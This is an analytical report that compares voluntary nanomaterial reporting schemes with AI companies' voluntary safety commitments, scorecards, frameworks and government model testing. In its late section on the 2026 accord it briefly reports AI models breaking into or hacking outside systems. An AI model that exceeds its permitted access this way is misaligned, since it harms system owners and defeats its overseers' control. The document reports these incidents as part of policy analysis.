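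After adding the programme's own submissions and removing duplicates, EPA counted 91 existing chemicals that firms were probably selling in nanoscale form. (Firms had also reported 91 materials by the July deadline, but the match is a coincidence.) Participants had reported 28 of these chemicals, with commercial production reported for 15 and only research materials for the other 13.

| What is counted | Reported | Estimated total | Share reported |
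|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations, by the July 2008 deadline | 16 | more than 161 approached | under 10% |
| Organisations, by December 2008 | 29 | more than 161 approached | about 18% at most |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, reported in any form | 28 | 91 | 31% |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, reported as in commercial production | 15 | 91 | 16% |
| Individual nanomaterials | 123 | about 1,800 (Denison's figure) | 7% |

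EPA described the gap as "nearly two-thirds" of the chemicals. In fact 63 of 91 is 69%, slightly more than two-thirds.

EPA separately estimated that about 90% of the individual materials probably on sale had gone unreported. This figure is worse than the one for chemicals because one chemical can come in many forms. EPA counted titanium dioxide particles of 10 and 20 nanometres as different nanomaterials, even when they had the same crystal structure. If a firm reported only one of them, the chemical counted as reported, but the other material could still be missing.

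The 90% figure is also less certain. EPA did not give the total it was based on, and EDF gave three different ones. EDF's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) gives "more than 1,000" materials, while Denison's blog post first gave more than 1,600 and then corrected that to more than 1,800. The 123 materials reported would be at most 12%, 8% or 7% of those totals. All three rates are too high for commercial materials, because many of the 123 were only for research.

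EPA acknowledged weaknesses in the two databases, neither of which could show what a particular company produced. Some of the flaws make the reporting rate look too low. Both databases could include products that the Toxic Substances Control Act excludes or exempts, such as cosmetics and pesticides, and foreign suppliers' products that may never have reached the United States. Nanowerk did not separate research materials from commercial ones, and the Wilson Center did not check whether a product contained a nanomaterial.

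Other flaws make the rate look too high. The Wilson Center would probably miss a product if its maker did not advertise the nanomaterial inside. Of the 15 chemicals that firms reported as commercial, four were in neither database. If the databases missed the same proportion of all commercial chemicals, the true total would be about 119 and the rate about 13%. This correction is rough because the firms that volunteered were not a random sample. But errors in the opposite direction would have to be very large for the true rate to be high. Even if half of the 91 chemicals did not belong on the list, and all 15 reported ones did, firms would have reported only a third of the rest as commercial.

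These rates for chemicals exclude carbon nanotubes, the materials that worried toxicologists most. Nanowerk's database listed more than 400. Eleven American participants reported multi-walled nanotubes and three reported single-walled ones, according to the OECD. The programme also helped EPA find several companies that had not yet filed the required new-chemical notices for nanotubes or fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules).

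### Success or failure?

EPA wrote in its interim report that the programme "can be considered successful". It argued that participants had supplied valuable data, especially on uses and workplace precautions, that it could not otherwise have obtained in less than a year. Participants had also reported 12 of the 14 types of nanomaterial in the OECD's testing programme. Four companies had agreed to support more testing, and EPA thought it now knew enough to take further steps towards evaluating the risks.

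EDF read the same report as an admission of failure. In EDF's press release, Denison said that EPA had "squandered precious time" on a programme that informed people had warned would not work. EDF stressed that firms had reported only one-seventh of the chemicals. Its figure is lower than EPA's 31% because it included chemicals that firms made at the nanoscale only for research, and there were many more of these. EDF also pointed out that the four companies had agreed only to consider testing.

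EPA and EDF hardly disagreed about the numbers. EPA compared what it had learned with what it would have known without the programme, while EDF compared it with what a regulator needs. In 2005, the advisory committee had suggested judging a voluntary programme by criteria that included the participation rate and the amount and quality of the information. EPA's own report lists higher participation and more information among its remaining needs.

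EDF's reading is more convincing, because EPA had set up the programme to provide "a firmer scientific foundation for regulatory decisions" and, although it learned a good deal about what some firms were making, it learned little about whether those materials were harmful. EPA reported that no submission had yet given it reason to act against an unreasonable risk. That is weak reassurance, because so few submissions included toxicity data. In the same report, EPA said it would consider compulsory reporting and testing, which Denison took as the agency's first public acknowledgement that both would be necessary.

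### Requests in other countries

Several other governments tried voluntary requests, and most did poorly. An Australian survey drew 26 replies, only nine of them from organisations working with nanomaterials. Officials classed the response as very low and found the results inconsistent with market research. In Germany, a federal institute ran a survey with the chemical industry's trade association, which removed firms' names from the answers. The survey drew 217 replies, 45 of them from firms working with nanomaterials, but its response rate was still below 40%, as was Ireland's.

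Denmark did better, with a response rate of 40% to 60%. Its survey, which the Nanotechnology Industries Association dates to 2007, ran for only 28 days. The Danish authorities hired a consultant who knew the industry, kept the questions simple and let firms stop partway through. Of the 75 firms that replied, 24 worked with nanomaterials. The authorities were then confident that they knew how widely firms used nanomaterials, but they recognised that they lacked data on the materials' safety.

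The most successful request came from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, with a response rate above 80%. The ministry asked about six materials, including carbon nanotubes and titanium dioxide. It consulted firms while drafting the survey and then sent it to individual companies. It also asked for more information than Denmark did, and firms provided it. All the firms that reported titanium dioxide (eight), fullerenes (six) or multi-walled nanotubes (three) had data on human toxicity.

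Japan's result is the best evidence that firms will volunteer safety data, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Firms had been making four of the six materials for decades, so they had time to study them. The ministry also knew which companies to ask, whereas Britain and the United States were partly trying to identify them. The Czech Republic's response rate was above 80% too, but firms there had to answer. Czech officials warned that they might still have missed companies that were not on their list.

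## Why did most firms not report, and did company codes fill the gap?

Firms that ignore a voluntary request seldom say why, and most of the evidence about their reasons comes from Britain, where officials consulted firms before the reporting scheme opened, asked for feedback while it ran and telephoned some of them near the end. Citing a 2008 conference talk on the scheme, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment (2010) gives five reasons for the poor response: Defra was pursuing too many aims at once, smaller firms found the data expensive to collect, some producers were unsure whether the scheme applied to them, and firms didn't know who would see their data or what they would gain by sending it.

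### Cost, secrecy and doubt about scope

Several people who answered the 2006 consultation worried about the burden on small firms, and one warned that the amount of data on the form might put companies off. But Defra did not expect firms to complete every field and promised not to ask for new animal tests, so a firm could have reported without much work or expense. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory also had trouble finding volunteers when it offered to visit firms and assess workers' exposure itself. Only four companies took part, according to JD Supra's *UK Report Assesses Workplace Exposure*. The burden of reporting must have mattered to some firms, but it cannot fully explain why most did not report.

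Confidentiality was a more common concern. Many respondents told Defra that companies were very unlikely to hand over anything that could help a competitor if it became public. Defra promised confidentiality, but it could not rule out requests under freedom of information law and said only that it would consult the firm if one arrived. Two respondents worried instead that firms would use commercial sensitivity as an excuse to choose which data to send.

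Some companies would not even talk to researchers. For their report to Defra, *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries*, Groves, Frater and colleagues (2009) asked 50 companies for interviews about how they handled their responsibilities to society. Thirteen declined, many citing business confidentiality, and 15 never replied. Four said that they were not technically involved in nanotechnology.

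Those four show how easily a firm could decide that a request did not apply to it. By April 2007, firms had told Defra that the scheme's scope was unclear. That July, the government's Advisory Committee on Hazardous Substances recommended that Defra explain the scheme's purpose better and state more explicitly which data it wanted. Defra issued a supplementary guide in 2008. It also ran a telephone survey and offered help, but according to the Institute of Technology Assessment, even this produced only one more response. The government's final count was 13, two more than Denison's. Clearer instructions and free help evidently did little on their own, although they came late, when most firms had probably already decided whether to report.

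The evidence that firms feared regulation or stigma is indirect. Defra had said that it would use the data to decide on controls, so a firm that reported a worrying test result would have given Defra grounds to restrict its product. Almost all the companies that Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that compulsory rules beyond the existing ones could be very destructive. A cosmetics company expected consumers to read a "nano" label as a warning. None of the companies said that such fears had kept them from reporting, but a firm with that motive would have had good reason to cite confidentiality or lack of time instead.

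### What made earlier voluntary programmes work

In *The challenges of adopting voluntary health, safety and environment measures* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for lessons in a sample of the more than 200 voluntary environmental programmes in the United States. According to Nanowerk's summary of their findings, *Implementing successful voluntary nanotechnology environmental programs appears to be a challenge* (2007), firms in the successful programmes had a clear incentive to join, such as lower costs, good publicity or technical help. They signed commitments and reported regularly, and outsiders had enough information to judge their progress. Governments also threatened harsher measures, such as legislation, if firms did not cooperate.

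The British scheme did badly against this list. Defra had consulted widely and designed the scheme openly, but Hansen found no signed commitments, no regular reporting by firms, no check on data quality and little sign of publicity or technical help. Defra added technical help in 2008, but not the publicity or the threat. Because the successful programmes combined several of these elements, we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

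Without a firm deadline, firms could easily put off reporting. Several respondents to the British consultation saw little point in running the scheme for more than a few months if it collected only existing data, and another suggested a single year to convey urgency. Defra kept the scheme at two years so that firms could add to their reports later. In the United States, EPA kept accepting reports after its six-month target, which 13 of the first 29 participants missed.

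Firms also got little in return for reporting. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) proposed that Defra publish a list of participating companies for customers and investors to see, and that it give participants feedback on what the scheme was finding. EPA did publish a list of participants, but the response to its scheme was still poor, so such recognition probably mattered little to most companies.

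The two academies also told Defra to make the scheme compulsory "without delay" if few firms took part. EPA's advisers had gone further in 2005 and asked for a backstop rule to be drafted in advance. Drafting early matters because a rule can take years to write. A company that ignored EPA in 2008 knew no draft existed, and the compulsory rule came nine years later.

British firms had no more to fear from not reporting. After the scheme closed, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended compulsory reporting. The UK government replied in 2009 that it had not settled on a design but believed a revised version of the earlier scheme would meet the need. It would reconsider compulsory reporting if the new scheme was voluntary and industry did not respond. The likely consequence of ignoring the first scheme was therefore a second voluntary one.

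### One firm's choice

EPA's estimates for its later compulsory rule help to explain why not reporting was attractive. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request* estimates that completing one form takes 136.6 hours and costs $10,439 in 2018 prices. Small extras, such as registering to file online and justifying confidentiality claims, bring a first report to about $10,815. The estimate includes no new testing, and neither did the voluntary programme of 2008, so the work should be broadly similar.

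Suppose that 50 firms make similar materials. Each report helps regulators write sensible rules and reassures customers, which is worth a hypothetical $2,000 to each firm, including the one that reports. One report is then worth $100,000 to the industry, far more than the $10,815 it costs. But the firm that files it pays the whole cost and receives only $2,000 of the benefit, so it loses $8,815.

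| Situation | Firm stays silent | Firm reports |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, all rivals silent | $0 | −$8,815 |
| No penalty, all rivals report | $98,000 | $89,185 |
| 10% chance of a $100,000 fine, all rivals silent | −$10,000 | −$8,815 |
| 10% chance of a $100,000 fine, all rivals report | $88,000 | $89,185 |

Without a penalty, each firm does better by not reporting, whatever its rivals do, even though all 50 would be much better off if everyone reported. Any expected penalty above $8,815 makes reporting the better choice. A reward of the same size would too, but it is harder to provide. Good publicity may be worth that much to a well-known company, but probably not to a small supplier of powders to other manufacturers.

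When rivals stayed silent, a firm had less reason to report than the table suggests. If it reported alone, it risked revealing something about its products, learned nothing about its rivals' products, and became the only company whose materials officials could examine. A firm with ten nanomaterials would have had to spend more than $100,000 to report them all, but it could report one and still claim to be taking part, since EPA could not check.

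A penalty also works only if the regulator can find the firms that fail to report. If the chance of being caught is 2% rather than 10%, the fine has to exceed $440,000 to have the same effect. Governments that had no list of manufacturers would have struggled at first to enforce even a compulsory rule.

### Data that did not exist

A penalty can make a firm hand over data it holds, but not data it never collected. Defra understood the difference and wanted participants to say where they had data they did not wish to disclose, but it could learn nothing this way about firms that never took part.

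A survey of German and Swiss companies gives a better idea of how much data existed. Between December 2005 and February 2006, Helland, Scheringer and colleagues sent written questions to 135 companies that sold nanomaterial products (*Risk Assessment of Engineered Nanomaterials*, 2007). Forty replied, 25 of which had fewer than 100 employees. Each answered for the product it made in the largest volume. Twenty-six said they did no risk assessment of their nanomaterials, 13 said they did one sometimes or always, and one skipped the question. The researchers deliberately left "risk assessment" undefined, so a company could have counted almost any procedure.

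Only ten of the 40 companies reported testing for toxicity. Nine of these had looked at short-term effects and four at cancer. Another 18 had done no tests, and the remaining 12 did not know or did not answer. At least 45% of the companies therefore had no toxicity data of their own to give, even if they were willing to report. Between half and two-thirds, depending on the stage of the product's life, felt sure that none of the material could escape, but only four had investigated whether people or other organisms might take it up.

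The survey's response rate was 30%, so it might have missed the more careful companies. Many large firms declined by letter, saying that risk assessment was important to them but giving no details. Four of the six large companies that replied assessed risks, compared with seven of the 25 small ones, but the sample was too small to establish that size mattered. The researchers calculated that even if all 95 companies that had not replied were assessing their risks, about one in five of the 135 would not be.

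American results were somewhat better. Technology Law Source's *Survey Regarding Nanorelated EHS Practices by New England Companies* (2007) reports that 53% of 43 companies were taking steps to manage risks specific to nanomaterials. But a company can give its workers masks without knowing how toxic a nanomaterial is. In the German and Swiss survey, six of the nine companies that limited workers' exposure did not report any risk assessment. Baier-Anderson's *Wishful Thinking ≠ Safety* (2008) notes that the larger New England companies also believed, on very little data, that they were managing risks properly.

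Helland and colleagues concluded that legally requiring producers to supply information would be the most effective solution. This would deal with data that firms were withholding, but it would not fill the rest of the gap unless firms also had to run tests, which EPA's 2017 rule did not require. Without a testing requirement, governments had to pay for the research themselves. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had urged them to do so from the start, arguing that voluntary reports could supplement publicly directed research but not replace it.

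### Company and research codes

If companies had assessed their own materials thoroughly, the failure of the government schemes would have mattered less. The most detailed guide to doing so was the Nano Risk Framework, which the chemical company DuPont and Environmental Defense (as EDF was then called) published in 2007. It has six steps:

1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its properties, hazards and possible exposures, from manufacture to disposal.
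3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Assess the ways of managing them.
5. Decide what to do, record the decision and act on it.
6. Review the decision as new information arrives, and adapt.

The framework also recommends specific tests, unlike the vaguer codes. The International Risk Governance Council, quoted by the Institute of Technology Assessment, called it "probably the most detailed and, at the same time, practical code available". DuPont tried it on three projects, involving a titanium dioxide light stabiliser, carbon nanotubes in plastics, and iron particles for cleaning up groundwater.

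Hansen told Nanowerk that the framework offered companies plenty of guidance but hardly any incentive to follow it beyond a reputation for responsibility and the chance to exchange information. A coalition of trade unions and campaign groups, including the ETC Group and Friends of the Earth, rejected a draft of it in April 2007, arguing that it distracted from the need for government oversight. EDF did not regard the framework as a substitute for oversight either. Baier-Anderson, an EDF scientist, recommended it in 2008 but wrote that making guidance available was "not sufficient to ensure companies actually assess" their risks.

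Companies that use the framework receive no certificate, so outsiders cannot easily count them. Published documents suggest that few firms in Britain publicly did anything as thorough. Groves and colleagues examined the websites of 78 companies with nanotechnology interests and substantial operations in Britain. They found 68 relevant reports, policies and codes, of which only eight explicitly mentioned the company's work on nanotechnology. They left DuPont out of the main sample as an "extreme outlier".

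The Responsible Nano Code was broader and less specific. The Royal Society, the investment firm Insight Investment and the Nanotechnology Industries Association began work on it in 2006, and a government-backed technology network joined later. It has seven principles, with examples of good practice. For instance, company boards should take responsibility for nanotechnology, and firms should protect workers and regularly disclose what they are doing. A few industry groups adopted the code in original or modified form. But nobody monitored its use, so by 2010 the Institute of Technology Assessment could not say how many companies used it or what they had changed because of it.

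The European Commission's code of February 2008 covered research and mainly addressed scientists and the governments that fund them. Its seven principles included precaution, openness and researchers' accountability for the possible consequences of their work. It had no checklist or indicators to show whether a laboratory was complying, and EU countries could choose whether to adopt it. A code like this might influence which projects receive funding, but it could not produce the missing toxicity data on products already for sale.

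Switzerland's six largest retailers wrote a stronger code in 2008. It required suppliers in the food sector to disclose how they used nanomaterials, the benefits and possible dangers, and how they managed the risks. The retailers dominated the Swiss market, so a supplier that refused could lose a large share of its sales. That threat could work like the fine in the example above, with no government involved. The Institute of Technology Assessment considered the code a strong measure because of this market power, but it does not report how many disclosures resulted. Retailers also lack this power over a company that sells nanotubes to battery manufacturers.

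### The case for starting with a request

Defra's main argument for a voluntary scheme was speed. The scheme needed no new law and opened less than six months after Defra published the proposal. If firms had responded, Defra would have had their data several years before France's compulsory register or EPA's rule took effect. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering agreed that voluntary reporting was a reasonable way to get information quickly, provided industry contributed.

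There was also a good reason not to fix the questions in law in 2006. Nobody knew then which properties of a nanomaterial best predicted harm, and the two academies acknowledged that they were unsure what information would answer that question. Respondents told Defra that many of the measurement techniques they needed did not exist yet. A compulsory form might have made hundreds of companies spend money recording the wrong things, and it would have been hard to correct. With a voluntary form, officials could change the questions as they learned, much as Collingridge would have advised.

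Trust is harder to measure, but officials had reason to value it because they depended on companies to explain new materials that few people outside the industry understood. A firm facing prosecution is likely to say as little as possible. The firms that Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted to exchange more information with regulators, and many saw an industry code, perhaps endorsed by government, as a big step forward. According to the Institute of Technology Assessment, Defra and the Nanotechnology Industries Association argued that even the few British responses gave officials a rough idea of which nanomaterials were in use, which they had lacked before.

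These are good arguments for starting with voluntary requests, but they weaken over time. A quick start does not help if firms do not send data, and officials can learn only a limited amount about their questions from 13 responses. Firms did not clearly become more willing to respond with practice, either. Nanowerk's *Limited response to Australian nanomaterials information call* (2010) reports that 22 companies responded to the Australian regulator's first voluntary request in 2006, and only seven to its second in 2008.

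Hansen and Tickner proposed a voluntary period of no more than three years, which would have kept most of the advantages. Companies could have developed methods during that time, and regulators could have learned from them while drafting the permanent rules. After that, companies would have had to report before selling a nanomaterial. The British and American schemes both closed within three years, but no compulsory rule was ready to follow them.

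## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

The White House already knew which AI companies to ask when it sought voluntary commitments in 2023, an advantage that Defra and EPA never had. That July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

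The companies promised to attack their own models to find flaws ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities, help people recognise AI-made sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, research the risks to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

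In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the narrower and stricter Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several were newcomers, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which dangerous capabilities it would test for and what it would do if it found them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits set in advance.

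Only a few well-known companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a refusal to sign by one of them makes the news. Nobody noticed when a powder supplier ignored Defra's reporting form. Signing is also easier than reporting, because a company can sign without handing over any data. The participation rate showed that the nanomaterial schemes had failed, but it is a poor measure of whether AI commitments work. The weak points of the AI commitments are what the companies promised, whether anyone can check it, and how long the promises last.

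### What the companies could show

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used them to assess all 16 signatories. They counted only what a company had itself made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately, agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

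The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

The results for particular promises are more informative than the totals:

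| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

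Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them. Every company got the point for joining a forum because all 16 belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. The commitment to mark AI-made sound and images had the highest average of the eight, 92%, but half the companies got full marks because they didn't make models that produce either. Without that commitment, the overall average falls below 50%.

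Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results. Only 17% can be right, because no company got full marks, and the average would be under 21% even if the other five had all scored two-thirds.

A score of 53% means that outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised. The companies may have kept some of those promises without publishing evidence, since only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The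 score also does not measure how much the promises changed what companies did, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

Much of this follows from how the White House wrote the commitments. It asked companies to "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without saying what would count as doing so. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than anything then available, so on a strict reading a company that stayed just behind the leaders had promised very little. The September version instead used each company's own best model as the benchmark. The White House also created no way to monitor the results. Wang and colleagues recommend asking each signatory to report publicly after six months on what it has done for each commitment. This resembles the regular reporting that Hansen and Tickner found in successful environmental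 programmes.

### Later scorecards

Outside researchers have done some of the monitoring that governments did not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that scores developers on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers themselves compiled public information on ten companies. For the second, in May 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did so, disclosing some information for the first time. Companies evidently disclosed more in response to specific questions and a published ranking than they had under a general promise. But the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies.

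The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a broader and more recent assessment. The institute gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a company survey, and arranged it under 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

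These grades are more subjective than the scores from Wang and colleagues. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the grades, is a campaign group that has called for a pause in AI development. The institute also grades companies against what the reviewers think safety requires, which may be more than the companies promised. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, but no company got above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of much more capable systems. Companies have become fairly good at describing their precautions, but the reviewers doubt that the precautions would work.

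Companies are inconsistent even about disclosure. When the institute released the previous edition, Cumming (2025) reported as a success, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five leading companies had answered its survey for the first time. Some reports have also come late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A report published after release is of little use in deciding whether to release the model.

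### Frameworks that change

Safety frameworks are the AI industry's counterpart to the Nano Risk Framework, but their use is easier to observe. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one. Several had expanded theirs, including Google DeepMind, which added sections on manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had also promised frameworks at Seoul, but more than a year after the deadline the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full one.

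A framework matters most when a company finds something dangerous, and the reviewers criticised the frameworks' provisions for that situation. They wanted measurable thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt deployment without senior executives' agreement. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to deployment decisions.

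Companies can also rewrite the frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

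A reasonable argument for the change is that if one developer stops and the others continue, the world may be no safer, and the most cautious company loses its influence over the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good practices spread when recruits and customers prefer careful companies, because rivals then have to copy them. He thinks this works better for a company that is ahead.

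But if every company makes its pause conditional on the others, each can cite a rival that hasn't stopped, and nobody has to stop, much as each nanomaterial firm did better by not reporting. A conditional promise could still work if somebody outside the companies could confirm that all of them had stopped, but the frameworks don't provide for this. The original promises were at least definite enough for outsiders to hold a company to them. Losing them is a larger failure than a low score for publishing documents, because much of the purpose of the Seoul commitments was to avoid releasing dangerous models.

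### Europe's code with a law behind it

The EU legislated first, passing its AI Act in 2024, and then had independent experts write a voluntary code to help developers comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

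A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The Commission says this brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, the code creates no binding obligations of its own, and a company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act but must show compliance another way. Companies therefore have an incentive to take part, which Defra's scheme lacked.

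Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports the first count of signatories, on 1 August 2025. The Commission's current list is shorter, with 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

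Meta's refusal to sign the code shows why the law matters. Under a purely voluntary scheme, Meta would have had no obligations, but it must still comply with the Act and gave up only a convenient way of doing so. Signing the code does not guarantee good practice. Mistral signed all of it and came last in the AI Safety Index, although the reviewers also assessed things the code doesn't cover.

It is too early to say whether the code has changed what companies do. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the underlying rules on new models until 2026, and cannot enforce them on models already on the market until 2027. Companies that signed in August 2025 therefore had at least five months in which breaking the code carried no legal penalty.

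### Letting governments test the models

A government that can test a model doesn't have to rely on the developer's description of it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to their models. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of the other 14 companies that signed the White House commitments was sharing non-public information with the government by the end of that year. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, and late in 2024 the two institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

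Participation has since grown. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order that lets developers give US security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The agencies cannot approve or block a launch. Later that month, Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models, and that the White House was pressing Meta to do the same. EPA could rarely have singled out a company that had not joined, as the White House did with Meta.

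The public cannot judge these tests. Sherri Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the government had not disclosed the text of its testing framework, what it would measure or when testing would begin. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* shows that the text was still unpublished in September. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them, but that does not justify hiding what the tests cover or when they start. In the nanomaterial programmes, firms kept data from the public by claiming confidentiality. Here the government is also withholding the terms of the test, so outsiders cannot tell what it means for a model to have been reviewed.

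The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar criticism, arguing that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" when they could have evidence to verify.

### New promises in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the whole process and ensure that problems are fixed.

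The Accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who should check a company's work, and its outside audits address one of the main complaints about safety frameworks. But the auditors report to the company's own board. The Accord creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". It says legislation might eventually make sense, a commitment about as firm as Defra's promise to act if the need became apparent. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

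The signatories had sometimes been willing to disclose bad news, and their recent disclosures showed why such controls were needed. Anthropic had reported four break-ins by its models, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. By contrast, the nanomaterial firms that volunteered information to EPA had seldom included even toxicity data. But disclosing an accident does not make up for failing to act on a warning. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

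The best recent evidence that a developer will make a real sacrifice for safety is Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision, and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

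Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects on alignment and related problems, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, as Amodei had promised in September.

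All of this is hard to dismiss as publicity, because time and researchers are what a company in a race can least spare. But Anthropic chose the delay itself, which is different from keeping a promise under pressure. The company set the standard that its next model must meet, and in the same year it weakened its earlier commitment to pause. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

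In his November essay, Amodei also goes beyond voluntary action, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies can advance. Until such a law exists, Anthropic decides whether its security and alignment are good enough to resume training in January. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic may be able to tell whether its decision is right, but they are there at the company's invitation.

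## How did regulators decide what counts as a nanomaterial?

A compulsory rule must define what it covers clearly enough for inspectors and courts to recognise it. Defra's voluntary scheme could set a generous upper limit of 200 nanometres and let firms judge whether it applied to them, because a firm that judged wrongly faced no penalty. A government that wanted to compel firms had to specify which powders its rule covered when nobody could say which ones were dangerous.

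### One molecule, one substance

The Toxic Substances Control Act already used molecular identity as a test, though Congress wrote the Act long before carbon nanotubes were on sale. On 28 January 2008, the day its voluntary programme opened, EPA released a paper on how the test applied to nanomaterials, according to EPA's *Nanotechnology under the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

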